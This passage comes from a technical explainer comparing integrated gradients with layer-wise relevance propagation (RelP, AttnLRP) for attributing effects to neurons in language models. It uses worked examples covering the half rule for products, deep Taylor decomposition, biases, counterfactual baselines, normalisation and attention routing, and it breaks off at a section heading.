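The half rule halves the gradient at each such product, which restores the total to n. In code, one does this without changing the forward pass by writing the product as half of itself plus a constant equal to the other half. Without the rule, the doubling would change the ranking of neurons because it compounds along each path and so affects some neurons more than others. Relevance that passes back through ten gated MLPs would grow by a factor of 1,024, while relevance that bypasses them along the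 residual stream would not grow. Early neurons would therefore look far too important. Pythia's plain MLPs contain no such product, so they do not need the rule.

An equal split also has a justification in cooperative game theory. Achtibat and colleagues show that Shapley values with a baseline of zero divide a product of N factors into N equal parts, so each share depends on how many factors one uses to write the product.

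Arora and colleagues prove that RelP with the half rule satisfies completeness without numerical integration. Their proof covers activations multiplied by coefficients, which corresponds to a zero baseline, and doesn't carry over to counterfactual baselines. In the min(1, g + u) example, if both neurons have a baseline value of 0.5, the metric is 1 at both the baseline and the actual values, so completeness requires the attributions to sum to 0. RelP instead gives each neuron (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25.

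### What the score estimates

IG estimates the effect of patching one neuron, or a share of the effect of patching its layer. LRP has no such target quantity. Bach and colleagues define it as a set of constraints on how relevance flows and say that it is neither an algorithm nor the solution to an optimisation problem, so procedures that give different scores can all satisfy the definition. The definition does not involve changing a neuron and observing the result. Ancona and colleagues say that the scores from backpropagation methods in general can hardly be related directly to a change in the output.

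Arora and colleagues describe RelP as attribution on a "replacement model", a copy of the original that uses linear approximations in place of the nonlinear operations. In a model with plain MLPs, such as pythia-1b, the copy is entirely linear in any neuron's value, so the RelP score, (a − b) × ρ, equals the drop in the logit difference when a researcher patches that neuron in the copy. The copy keeps attention weights, divisors and activation ratios fixed at their values from the actual prompt, whereas in the real model they would respond to the patch. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues judge RelP by how closely its scores track the effects of patching in the real model, which has to be measured because the propagation rules don't determine it.

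Even this limited equivalence fails in gated MLPs. Suppose a neuron feeds only the up projection of one later neuron. In the frozen copy, patching the first neuron changes the later neuron's value in direct proportion, with no doubling. The half rule still halves the first neuron's score, because it keeps the total correct by giving the two factors equal shares. The score is therefore half the effect of the patch.

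### The deep Taylor account and its critics

The main attempt to derive the rules from something more basic is deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2017. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, restate the method and dispute that it provides a foundation for the rules.

The idea starts from a first-order Taylor expansion. Choose a "root point" r near the input x, at which the function is zero. Then

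F(x) ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (r)

and each term is the relevance of one input. For a whole network this works badly. The gradients of deep networks are noisy, a root can be hard to find, and the nearest one may differ from the input by a tiny, uninterpretable change. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one layer at a time. They treat the relevance of each unit as a function of the layer below, choose a root point for that function and expand it, then repeat the process until they reach the input. The propagation rules come from different choices of root.

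The relevance of each input can depend heavily on the point chosen for the expansion. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) outputs 2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, and its slope with respect to each input is 1. The function is zero at (0, 0), and expanding from there gives each input a relevance of 1. It is also zero at (−1, 1), which gives relevances of 2 and 0, and at (−4, 4), which gives 5 and −3. All three pairs add up to the output, 2.

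Sixt and Landgraf prove that the problem persists in the recursive version. If the root points stay constant when a layer's input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to gradient × activation, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to do better than that method. If the root points vary with the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf add that Shapley values follow uniquely from four axioms, while deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

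Sixt and Landgraf also object that the expansion is often invalid. A ReLU network is linear within small regions, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input. The standard shortcut for choosing roots does not ensure this, and in a small trained network they found a substantial number of samples whose roots lay outside the region. Smooth activation functions do not solve this problem, because the recursion then produces derivatives of as high an order as the network has layers. This makes the expansion difficult to apply to transformers with GELU or SiLU.

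An earlier study led by Sixt found that some LRP rules gave the same explanation even after the researchers randomised the last layer's parameters. That finding is less relevant here because it concerns rules whose backward matrices contain only positive numbers, whereas the epsilon rule also passes on negative shares, as h₂ did in the small network.

The criticism that deep Taylor decomposition is too permissive does apply to the transformer rules. Achtibat and colleagues present AttnLRP as an application of that theory, but they change the reference point from one operation to the next. For the softmax, they expand around the actual input and let a bias term absorb relevance. For normalisation, they expand around zero, because expanding around the actual input would let the bias term absorb almost all the relevance. For a product, they expand around the actual input again, but remove the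 bias term or divide it equally between the factors. If the bias term absorbed relevance here too, each factor would receive the full relevance of the product, which is the doubling that the half rule removes.

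## When the two scores are equal or nearly equal

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients (IG) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) give the same scores on a linear map, on an activation function that is zero at zero, and on a product of two numbers. Their scores can still differ on a network built from these operations, because IG averages slopes over the whole computation, while LRP averages them one operation at a time. The results below concern the inputs of a function F with F(0) = 0. They apply to a layer of neurons if F is the part of the network above that layer and the whole layer moves from zero to its actual values.

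### Single operations

For a linear map F(x) = w · x, the slope with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ everywhere, so its average over any path is also wᵢ and the IG score is wᵢxᵢ. The epsilon rule starts with a relevance of F and assigns input i the fraction wᵢxᵢ / F of it, which is also wᵢxᵢ. Gradient × input (gradient × activation at the network's input) has the same value. A stack of linear maps is itself linear, so the three scores are equal for a stack of any depth.

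Ancona and colleagues describe a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. If the investments are $100,000 and $1,000, both methods attribute $105,000 to the first and $10,000 to the second. Some trained networks behave almost like this linear model. When Ancona and colleagues tested a very shallow network that classified film reviews, IG, LRP, gradient × input and the removal of single inputs all gave equivalent results.

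**Activation functions.** Let f be an activation function with f(0) = 0 and let z be its input. The average slope between 0 and z is

(1/z) × ∫₀ᶻ f′(v) dv = f(z) / z

Integrated gradients and LRP both multiply z by f(z)/z, the factor that LRP uses in place of the derivative. Both methods therefore give z a score of f(z), while gradient × input gives z × f′(z). For SiLU at z = 1, f(z) is 0.73 and z × f′(z) is 0.93.

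The equality extends to a whole hidden layer without biases. Suppose that F(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ f(wⱼ · x), and write zⱼ for wⱼ · x. As x moves in a straight line from zero, each zⱼ also moves in a straight line from zero, so IG averages the slope of each unit over the same range as LRP. Both methods give

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ × wⱼᵢxᵢ × f(zⱼ) / zⱼ

One layer of activation functions with a linear readout therefore cannot separate the two methods, however sharply f curves.

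For the product g × u, IG moves both factors together from (0, 0) to (g, u). At a fraction t of the way, the slope with respect to g is tu, which averages u/2 over the path. The score of g is therefore gu/2, and so is the score of u. The half rule splits the product the same way.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early description of DeepLIFT, gave a more general rule for products eight years before AttnLRP. To score one factor, the rule multiplies its change from the reference by the midpoint of the other factor's reference and actual values. This equals the factor's IG score, because the other factor's average value on a straight path is its midpoint. With a reference of zero, each factor gets half of the product.

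### ReLU networks without biases

Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number α multiplies every pre-activation by α and changes none of their signs, so F(αx) = αF(x). The same ReLUs stay active along the whole path from zero to x, so the gradient is constant on that path. The average gradient used by IG therefore equals the gradient at x, and IG reduces to gradient × input.

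LRP also equals gradient × input here, as Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016, because a ReLU's ratio of output to input is the same as its slope. All three methods therefore give the same scores in the limit as ε goes to 0. The two-input network from the previous section, whose inputs scored 6 and −4 under LRP, has the same scores under IG because its slopes are 3 and −4 all along the path.

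Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove a more general version. If F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for every positive α, with k at least 1, then

IG = (1/k) × gradient × input

A ReLU network without biases has k = 1. A product of two inputs has k = 2, which also gives the half. Hesse and colleagues wanted to compute IG scores fast enough to use them during training, to penalise a model for relying on the wrong features. An earlier team that did this with ordinary IG had reported a thirty-fold increase in training time. Hesse and colleagues removed the biases from ordinary networks so that IG needed only one gradient, and found that accuracy fell surprisingly little in two applications. If the biases stay, LRP still equals gradient × input, but IG generally does not.

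For hidden neurons, the equality depends on IG moving all the neurons in the layer together. In network B, from the section on integrated gradients, LRP and gradient × activation both score the first neuron 2 and the second −1. IG gives the same scores when both neurons move together, but it gives 1 and −1 when each moves alone.

GELU and SiLU only approximate the ReLU case. At z = 3, GELU's ratio of output to input is 0.999 and its slope is 1.012, so gradient × input and LRP nearly agree there. At z = 1, the ratio is 0.84 and the slope is 1.08.

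### Averaged products and multiplied averages

Two activation functions in series are enough to make IG and LRP disagree, provided that the network has at least two inputs. (With one input and no biases, both methods give that input the whole output.) Consider

F(a, b) = (a² + b)²

at a = b = 1, and treat each square as an activation function. The inner square outputs 1, the outer square receives z = a² + b = 2, and the output is 4.

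Under LRP, the outer square's output-to-input ratio is 4/2 = 2, and the inner square's is 1. The score of a is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, and the score of b is 1 × 2 = 2.

For IG, both inputs equal t at a fraction t of the way along the path, so z = t² + t. The scores are

score of a = ∫₀¹ 2t × 2(t² + t) dt = 7/3

score of b = ∫₀¹ 2(t² + t) dt = 5/3

| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8 | 4 | 12 |
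| LRP | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| IG | 7/3 | 5/3 | 4 |

The score of b depends only on the outer square, whose slope is 2z. LRP averages that slope as z rises evenly from 0 to 2, which gives 2. On the IG path, z rises slowly at first and then faster, so low values of z take up more of the path and the average slope is 5/3.

The score of a also involves the inner slope, 2t, which averages 1 along the IG path. Both slopes increase toward the end of the path, so the average of their product, which is the score, is 7/3, larger than the product of their averages, 1 × 5/3 = 5/3. The difference, 2/3, is the covariance of the two slopes.

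This can reverse a ranking. If b increases to 1.1, LRP scores b above a (2.31 to 2.10), while IG scores a above b (2.47 to 1.94). Both pairs add up to the output of 4.41, so a completeness check would not reveal the disagreement.

The same thing happens inside a single gated neuron, whose value is SiLU(g) × u, where g and u are now the outputs of the gate and up projections. The methods agree on SiLU alone and on the product alone. When the two are combined, LRP always gives half the neuron's relevance to each projection, while the IG split depends on g. IG gives 56 percent to the gate and 44 percent to the up projection at g = 2, and 37 and 63 percent at g = −1. At g = −3, the gate gets −47 percent and the up projection 147 percent, because SiLU falls and then partly recovers as its input goes from 0 to −3. This split doesn't affect the gated neuron's own score, but it changes how much credit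 reaches earlier neurons through each projection.

How much the order of averaging matters in trained networks has to be tested. Ancona and colleagues note that the chain rule does not hold in general for average gradients, but they found that DeepLIFT usually approximated IG well on image and text classifiers, especially simple ones. DeepLIFT uses each activation function's average slope between a reference and the actual value. With a zero baseline, it is identical to epsilon-rule LRP if the network has no biases and its activation functions are zero at zero, so the finding also applies to LRP in such networks. The approximation was poor for an LSTM, a recurrent network with multiplicative gates. The DeepLIFT version tested had no special rule for products, so we can't infer from this result how well LRP with the half rule would do.

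### Sharing out interactions

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes attribution methods as different ways of dividing each term of a Taylor expansion around the baseline among the inputs. The paper calls terms that involve one input independent effects and terms that involve several inputs interaction effects.

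In the running example, the expansion is

(a² + b)² = a⁴ + 2a²b + b²

and the terms equal 1, 2 and 1. The first belongs to a and the last to b, so only the interaction term, 2a²b, is open to dispute. IG divides each interaction in proportion to the powers of the inputs. Here a has power 2 and b has power 1, so a gets 4/3 and b gets 2/3, which leads to the totals of 7/3 and 5/3. Shapley values divide an interaction equally among the inputs in it, for totals of 2 and 2. Setting one input to zero removes the whole interaction, so patching credits each input with 3, and the scores add up to 6 although the output is only 4.

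Deng and colleagues show that DeepLIFT follows the same proportional rule as IG, but applies it from one layer to the next. This layer-by-layer rule also explains the LRP scores, because the example has no biases and both squares are zero at zero. The inputs to the outer square are p = a² and b, so the interaction is 2pb. Both inputs have power 1 in this term, so they get equal shares, and p's share passes to a. The square in p = a² therefore does not affect how LRP divides the interaction.

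The account is less helpful for ReLU networks. Deng and colleagues describe epsilon-rule LRP with ReLUs as gradient × input, a single first-order term that leaves out every interaction. IG distributes all the interactions, yet the two methods are identical in a ReLU network without biases. The apparent contradiction arises because ReLU has a corner at zero and therefore no Taylor expansion there. Gradient × input also uses the gradient at the actual input, so it fits better with an expansion around that input, which *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) had used.

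Both papers suggest replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, to get some insight into ReLU networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* supports this substitution for IG by proving that IG scores for ReLU networks coincide with those for softplus approximations. The substitution is riskier for LRP because softplus produces very large ratios near zero.

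Deng and colleagues (2023) also checked their formulas numerically, using terms up to second order. For IG, the average error was 0.12 percent on a quadratic polynomial and 0.82 percent on a small network with sigmoid activations. They made the baseline by adding random noise to the input, and a baseline this close to the input favours a second-order approximation. They left out LRP and DeepLIFT because the formulas for those methods mainly describe propagation between adjacent layers, so the experiment confirms only the IG half of the comparison.

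### Integrated gradients composed layer by layer

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) keeps IG as the method for each step and changes only how the steps combine. The paper applies this method, Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, to BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. The method computes how much each input token contributes to each attention head's output and how much each head contributes to the layer's output. It then multiplies the two contributions and sums over heads. This chains averages together as LRP does, but with IG instead of propagation rules.

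IG explains a single number, but a head's output is a vector, so Suzuki and colleagues explain the distance between that vector and its value at the baseline. At each step they divide the contributions by their total to make them add up to 1, so the composed contributions also add up to 1. They then apply IG to the whole layer at once and measure the Euclidean distance between the resulting token contributions and the composed ones, averaged over 1,700 sentences and every layer and output token.

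With a zero baseline for the whole layer, the best composition was 0.769 away from the direct result. Using zero baselines in every step gave 0.777. These are large disagreements, since the lists (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are only 0.71 apart. With a different baseline, which replaces every token's vector with the vector of the token whose output is being explained, the best distance was 0.214. Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across baselines, because the baseline changes both the target and its scale.

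The larger distance probably has other causes besides the change in the order of averaging. The residual connection carries each token's vector past the attention heads. IG on the whole layer includes this contribution in the token's score, but the composed version includes only what passes through the heads. The residual connection contributes nothing to either result under the second baseline, because the token's own vector does not change. The composition also reduces each head's output to one number per token, whereas LRP keeps a separate relevance for every coordinate. The experiment shows that composed and direct IG can differ considerably within one transformer layer, but it scores tokens, so it does not measure how far LRP would be from IG on neurons.

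### Why single neurons favour agreement

The examples so far move every input all the way from zero, so the slopes can change a lot along the way. Changing a single neuron in a language model is a much smaller move. If the metric is nearly linear over the neuron's range, its average slope is close to its slope at the actual value, and IG is close to (a − b) times the ordinary gradient. Similarly, Ancona and colleagues found that in a digit classifier with tanh activations, gradient × input predicted the effect of removing one pixel better than the other gradient-based methods did.

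RelP is (a − b) times a modified gradient, so even when the change is small, the two scores agree only if the modified gradient is close to the ordinary one. This is easiest to check in the normalisation. The following argument is a derivation, not an experimental result, and its figure of 1 percent is illustrative.

Take a neuron in the last layer, at the final position, so that only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. Let **r₀** be the residual stream without the neuron's contribution, **w** the vector that the neuron adds, and **r** = **r₀** + **w**. Leaving aside learned offsets, the logit difference is

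m = **d** · **r** / ‖**r**‖

where **d** is a fixed vector and ‖**r**‖ is the length of **r**. (For LayerNorm, the same formula holds once the mean has gone from the stream.) The baseline is zero, and IG moves this neuron alone, as in the formula that Arora and colleagues give. The two scores are then

IG = **d** · **r** / ‖**r**‖ − **d** · **r₀** / ‖**r₀**‖

RelP = **d** · **w** / ‖**r**‖

and subtracting one from the other leaves

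IG − RelP = m₀ × (‖**r₀**‖ / ‖**r**‖ − 1)

where m₀ is the logit difference without the neuron. The gap between the scores depends only on how much the neuron changes the length of the stream.

Suppose **w** is orthogonal to **r₀** and 1 percent as long. By Pythagoras, adding **w** multiplies the stream's length by √(1 + 0.01²) ≈ 1.00005, an increase of 0.005 percent. If m₀ is 3.48, the average gap between the two verbs in pythia-1b, the scores differ by about 0.00017. Even a neuron score of 0.01 would be more than fifty times this difference. The vectors don't have to be exactly orthogonal. A random direction in pythia-1b's 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the stream, and a 1 percent write at that angle changes the length by roughly 0.03 percent. The argument fails for a neuron that writes along the stream, since its whole effect is to change the length.

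For neurons in earlier layers, the argument needs further assumptions, and making the neuron's write smaller does not remove the need for them.

- **Attention weights.** RelP treats them as constants, but in the real model they change in proportion to a small write. The sensitivity of a softmax weight s to its own attention score is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. Ignoring this response is reasonable if later heads attend almost entirely to one position, or if the neuron hardly affects their queries and keys.
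- **Later activation functions.** The neuron's effect has to pass mainly through units whose slope is close to their ratio of output to input, such as GELU units with large positive inputs, or bypass later MLPs along the residual stream.
- **Later gated MLPs.** The half rule reduces credit that flows through only one of the two factors, however small the change. Models with plain MLPs, including pythia-1b, avoid this problem.

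These conditions are easiest to meet near the end of the network, where few operations remain. They also assume that only one neuron's activation changes at a time. If all 8,192 neurons in one pythia-1b layer each added a vector 1 percent as long as the residual stream, in independent random directions, the sum of these vectors would be about 90 percent as long as the stream and would increase its length by about 35 percent. An IG implementation that changes a whole layer's activations at once can therefore change the normalisation substantially, even if no single neuron does.

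## When the two scores must differ

Integrated gradients (IG) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) select different top neurons only if they rank neurons differently. If LRP gave every neuron half its IG score, both methods would select the same top fifty. Nested products, biases, counterfactual baselines, normalisation and attention can all make the ratio between the two scores vary across neurons.

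### Products of three factors

With a zero baseline, IG and the half rule divide a product of two numbers in the same way, but they disagree once there is a third factor. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of computing x₁x₂x₃ at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, where the output is 24.

- If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, its last operation is 6 × 4. The half rule sends 12 to each side. The 12 that reaches the intermediate product then splits into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂, while x₃ keeps its 12.
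- If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, its last operation is 2 × 12. Now x₁ keeps 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

IG increases all three factors together from zero. At a fraction t along the path, the slope with respect to x₁ is 3t × 4t = 12t². This averages 4 over the path, so x₁ scores 2 × 4 = 8. The other two factors also score 8.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, x₁x₂ computed first | 6 | 6 | 12 |
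| LRP, x₂x₃ computed first | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| IG, all three move | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Setting one factor to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

This breaks implementation invariance, because the two networks have the same output and the same gradients for every input. They differ only in their intermediate product, which is 6 in one and 12 in the other, and LRP passes relevance through that value. This counterexample needs only multiplication, unlike the older one by Sundararajan and colleagues, which depended on rearranging ReLUs.

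The effect swaps the ranks of x₁ and x₃, and it grows with the number of factors. If a network multiplies ten factors one after another, the half rule assigns half of the output to the last factor and 1/512 to each of the first two, while IG assigns a tenth to every factor.

You et al. tested whether this matters in a trained network. They built two small attention networks that classify handwritten digits and left out the softmax, so that the order of multiplying queries, keys and values doesn't affect the output. The two networks had the same weights and an accuracy of around 85 percent. IG gave each pixel the same score in both. Scores from AttnLRP, the version of LRP that propagates through attention weights, had a correlation of 0.79 between the networks.

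The study also compared the scores with leave-one-out, which sets one pixel to zero and measures the change in the predicted class's logit. AttnLRP's correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07 in the two networks, and IG's was −0.37 in both. So IG passed the invariance test but did not predict the effect of removing a pixel. The signs of the correlations are hard to interpret because the study first divided each set of scores by its sum, and dividing by a negative sum reverses a correlation's sign.

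An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, so we cannot regroup them and repeat the test. Products still nest across layers because the output of one gated MLP can feed the gate of a later one. The half rule then gives a neuron less credit when more of these products lie between it and the output. IG that moves one neuron at a time does not reduce credit this way, since it gives each factor the full 24.

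### Biases and other fixed contributions

A unit that computes ReLU(x − 1) outputs 2 at x = 3. On the path from 0 to 3, the slope is 0 until x reaches 1 and 1 after that. The average slope is 2/3, so IG gives x a score of 3 × 2/3 = 2. LRP divides the output in proportion to the contributions to the pre-activation, which are 3 from x and −1 from the bias, so x gets 3 and the bias gets −1.

The two methods differ in whether they count the bias as a contributor. IG treats it as part of the function, at full strength from the start of the path. If the bias instead grew from zero together with x, the unit would compute ReLU(3t − t) = 2t, the ReLU's slope would be 1 throughout, and IG would also give 3 to x and −1 to the bias.

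The same problem arises for a neuron inside a transformer, even if the model has no bias parameters. A later unit receives input from the neuron and from the rest of the residual stream. When IG varies only the neuron, the rest of the stream stays fixed and acts as a bias. If the neuron contributes 3 and the rest contributes −1, patching the neuron to zero lowers the unit's output from 2 to 0. IG therefore gives the neuron a score of 2, while LRP gives it 3.

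A smoother activation function reduces the gap only slightly. With GELU in place of ReLU, the IG score is 2.11 and the LRP score is 2.93.

Suppose a second neuron adds 2.4 to the metric directly through the residual stream, with no activation function in between. Both methods score it at 2.4, so IG ranks it above the first neuron and LRP ranks it below. The rankings differ because the first neuron moves the later unit across its threshold. If the rest of the stream contributed +1 instead of −1, the ReLU unit would be active over the first neuron's whole range, and both methods would score that neuron at 3. The disagreement is therefore largest for neurons that switch later units on or off.

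### Counterfactual baselines

The half rule is correct for a two-factor product that starts from zero. With a counterfactual baseline, the factors start from their values on the other prompt. If a product moves from (g′, u′) to (g, u) along a straight line, the scores of the first factor are

IG = (g − g′) × (u + u′) / 2

RelP = (g − g′) × u / 2

where RelP uses the gradient on the actual prompt. The two scores are equal when u′ is zero, but RelP keeps the half for any other baseline too.

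For a move from (1, 2) to (3, 4), the product rises from 2 to 12.

| Method | g | u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| RelP, gradient from the actual prompt | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| RelP, gradient from the counterfactual prompt | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The last row matters because studies differ on which prompt to use for the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes the gradient on the corrupted input, so its scores estimate the effect of patching clean activations into the corrupted run. For a single product, adding the two versions of RelP gives exactly the IG scores. Computing both versions would require one more backward pass.

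The error is simplest when only one factor changes. Suppose g rises from 1 to 3 while u stays at 4, so the product rises by 8, from 4 to 12. IG gives g the full 8 because u is constant along the path. RelP gives g only 2 × 4/2 = 4, half the change. The other half is assigned to neither factor, because u has not changed and scores zero. Minimal pairs such as *The key to the cabinet* and *The keys to the cabinet* may make this common, because much of what the model computes is the same for both prompts.

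RelP's halving can change the ranking of neurons because the number of halvings depends on a neuron's route to the output. Suppose a neuron in the last layer has a patching effect of 0.6, and an earlier neuron has an effect of 1 but acts only through the up projection of one later gated MLP. If the methods differ in no other way, IG scores the two neurons 0.6 and 1, while RelP scores them 0.6 and 0.5, which reverses their order. If an earlier neuron's effect passes through three gated MLP products, each time through only one factor, its RelP score is an eighth of that effect.

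The choice of baseline barely changed which neurons RelP selected in pythia-1b. But pythia-1b has no gated MLPs, so this result gives little reason to expect the same in a gated model such as Llama.

### Normalisation

Because RMSNorm largely cancels any rescaling of the whole residual stream, IG runs into trouble when its path starts with the stream at zero. Let the stream have a root mean square of 1, and let the constant that RMSNorm adds under the square root be one millionth. At a fraction t of the way from zero, the normalised stream is

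t **r** / √(t² + 0.000001)

The normalised stream reaches 99.5 percent of its final value by t = 0.01. If the metric is linear in that stream, as a logit difference is after the final normalisation, nearly all of the metric's change happens in the first hundredth of the path.

With ten steps ending at the actual value, the first gradient comes from t = 0.1, where the metric is already almost flat, so the ten gradients together account for about 0.01 percent of the change. If the steps start at the baseline instead, the estimate is 100 times too large because the slope there is so steep. Even 1,000 steps that end at the actual value recover only about half of the change. Comparing the sum of the scores with the real change would reveal all three errors.

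LRP avoids the steep section by freezing the divisor at its value on the actual prompt, so it needs no steps. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, citing the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, say LayerNorm's nonlinearity is one reason plain attribution patching fails noticeably on the residual stream.

More integration steps would not make the two methods agree. In the earlier stream with coordinates 1 and 7, if the metric is the second normalised coordinate, 1.4, LRP gives the two coordinates scores of 0 and 1.4. The exact IG integral gives −0.23 and 1.63, because it also counts the first coordinate's effect on the divisor. The IG scores also depend on the small constant. Raising it from one millionth to one hundred-thousandth changes them to about −0.20 and 1.60.

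The difference is milder for neurons, because changing the output of a neuron or a single MLP layer leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. The earlier argument covered only neurons that add a short vector to the stream, and a neuron that adds a long one can still rank differently under the two scores. Suppose the final stream is (3, 4), the normalisation divides it by its length of 5, and the metric is the first coordinate of the result, 0.6.

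| Neuron in the last layer | Vector it adds | Metric without it | IG, moving alone | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 0.447 | 0.153 | 0.2 |
| Q | (0, 4) | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |

Neuron Q adds nothing to the coordinate that the metric depends on, so its RelP score is zero. But Q increases the norm of the residual stream, which shrinks that coordinate after normalisation, and IG counts this effect. Ranked by absolute score, Q is first under IG and last under RelP.

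RelP divides both neurons' vectors by the same 5, so the frozen divisor itself doesn't change their ranking. The reordering happens because freezing leaves out each neuron's own effect on the length of the stream, which differs from neuron to neuron.

### Attention routing

Because RelP freezes the attention weights, its score for a neuron includes the neuron's effect on the values that a later head copies, but not its effect on which positions the head copies from. IG includes both effects because it recomputes the weights at every step. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues justify freezing the weights as a way to conserve relevance. The head's output depends on its inputs both directly and through the weights, and correlations between the two can make the relevance fail to add up.

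Suppose a head attends to two positions whose values are 3 and 1, and the metric is the head's output. A neuron's only effect is to supply the entire query component that raises the first position's attention score. Without the neuron, both scores are 0, the head attends equally to both positions, and its output is 2. With the neuron, the first score might be 1.39, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and an output of 2.6. If the first score were 5 instead, the first weight would be 0.993 and the output 2.99.

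| Method | First score rises to 1.39 | First score rises to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect (size), exact IG | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| IG, ten steps | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| RelP | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| RelP+QK, no half rule for queries × keys | 0.44 | 0.07 |

AttnLRP recovers part of the effect. It applies the softmax's derivative at the actual scores, and the half rule then halves the result twice, once for each product in the head. A RelP+QK variant would let RelP's gradient pass through the softmax to the queries and keys. Without the two halvings, it would recover four times as much as AttnLRP.

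Neither does well in the second column. Once a head attends almost entirely to one position, a small change in the attention score hardly changes the weights, so the derivative is close to zero even though the neuron causes the head to attend there. IG captures the neuron's effect because its path includes the earlier stretch where the weights were still changing.

Ignoring the route through the attention weights changes how neurons rank, because neurons that affect only those weights lose all their credit, while neurons that affect only the values keep theirs. AttnLRP restores credit to the first group, but their scores fall as their attention heads become more selective.

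A study by You et al. found that AttnLRP predicted the effects of interventions less well than CP-LRP, which freezes the weights and sends relevance only through the values, as RelP does, although the argument above might suggest the opposite. The researchers used both methods to score the input tokens of BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, on two sentiment tasks, SST and the longer texts of IMDB. For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time and measured the change in the predicted class's logit. The table shows each method's average correlation with leave-one-out.

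| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, most of the gain came from later layers. Freezing the weights in the last six layers alone raised AttnLRP's correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while freezing them in the first six raised it only to 0.29.

You et al. suggest two ways in which the softmax rule goes wrong. When all attention scores are equal, the softmax still returns nonzero weights, and relevance can spread across tokens that have no real influence. When scores are large but similar, the derivative at that point poorly predicts the effect of removing one token. Comparing AttnLRP with CP-LRP doesn't isolate the softmax rule, because CP-LRP also skips AttnLRP's step of splitting relevance equally between attention weights and values.

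Another reasonable test besides leave-one-out is to remove tokens one after another, first from the most relevant end of each ranking and then from the least relevant end, and measure how far apart the two resulting curves are. On this test, AttnLRP scored slightly higher than CP-LRP on SST (0.83 to 0.79) and lower on IMDB (6.36 to 6.75). The leave-one-out ranking scored only 0.78 and 3.14, even though it is perfect for removing a single token.

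IG's low correlations with leave-one-out should be read with similar caution. IG moves all the token embeddings together, while leave-one-out masks a single token, so they measure different effects even when the integral is accurate.

### Choosing rules to suit the architecture

A defender of LRP could reply that these are faults of particular rules, since LRP is a framework whose users can choose better rules for each architecture. They could treat x₁x₂x₃ as a single operation and give each factor a third of the relevance, which reproduces the IG scores of 8. They could also use both prompts' gradients for a counterfactual baseline, or propagate relevance through queries and keys.

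Earlier researchers found that LRP scores depended on how a network implements batch normalisation, so they merged each such layer into the preceding convolution before computing scores. You et al. note that this technique does not address the products and softmax layers of transformers. Rezaei Jafari et al. accept that choosing rules adds work for each model, and suggest that more careful choices might improve the scores for attention outputs, where RelP's advantage over attribution patching was smaller.

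The reply is right that LRP scores will be consistent between teams if everyone rewrites a network in the same standard form before applying the rules. But this convention doesn't establish which form is right, and no rule for a single multiplication can reproduce IG in general. Suppose a network's last step is 6 × 4. If the 6 is itself an input, IG gives 12 to each factor. If the 6 is the product of inputs 2 and 3, IG gives those two inputs 16 in total and the 4 gets 8. The values, the product and the relevance at the last step are the same in both networks, so a rule that uses only those numbers must divide the relevance the same way in both and can match IG in at most one.

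This argument would not apply to a rule that also depended on how the 6 arose, but such a rule would no longer be local. To match IG everywhere, it would need to cover larger and larger parts of the network, until the method lost the simplicity that lets it run with little computation.

Relevance propagation rules can be judged by patching effects instead of by how well they match IG, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do. This is a reasonable standard for someone who wants to know what happens when a neuron changes. The rules then have to be chosen by experiment, and a rule that works in one setting may add little in another. For example, in the same type of model, freezing the attention weights raised the correlation with leave-one-out by 0.30 on SST but by only 0.01 on IMDB.

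Blocking the gradient from passing through other MLPs can also change the list of neurons considerably. Yao and colleagues block it when they score a neuron with RelP, so the score includes only effects that travel along the residual stream and through attention. When they repeated the scoring on pythia-1b without the block, the two versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, slightly fewer than the 44 that RelP and IG shared, and only 356 of their top 1,024. The 18 neurons of their final circuit were in the top 35 either way. They consider neither option clearly unbiased, because blocking the gradient gives too little credit to neurons that act through later MLPs, while allowing it can credit both a neuron and the later neurons that carry its effect.

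## Measured overlap between the neurons the two methods select

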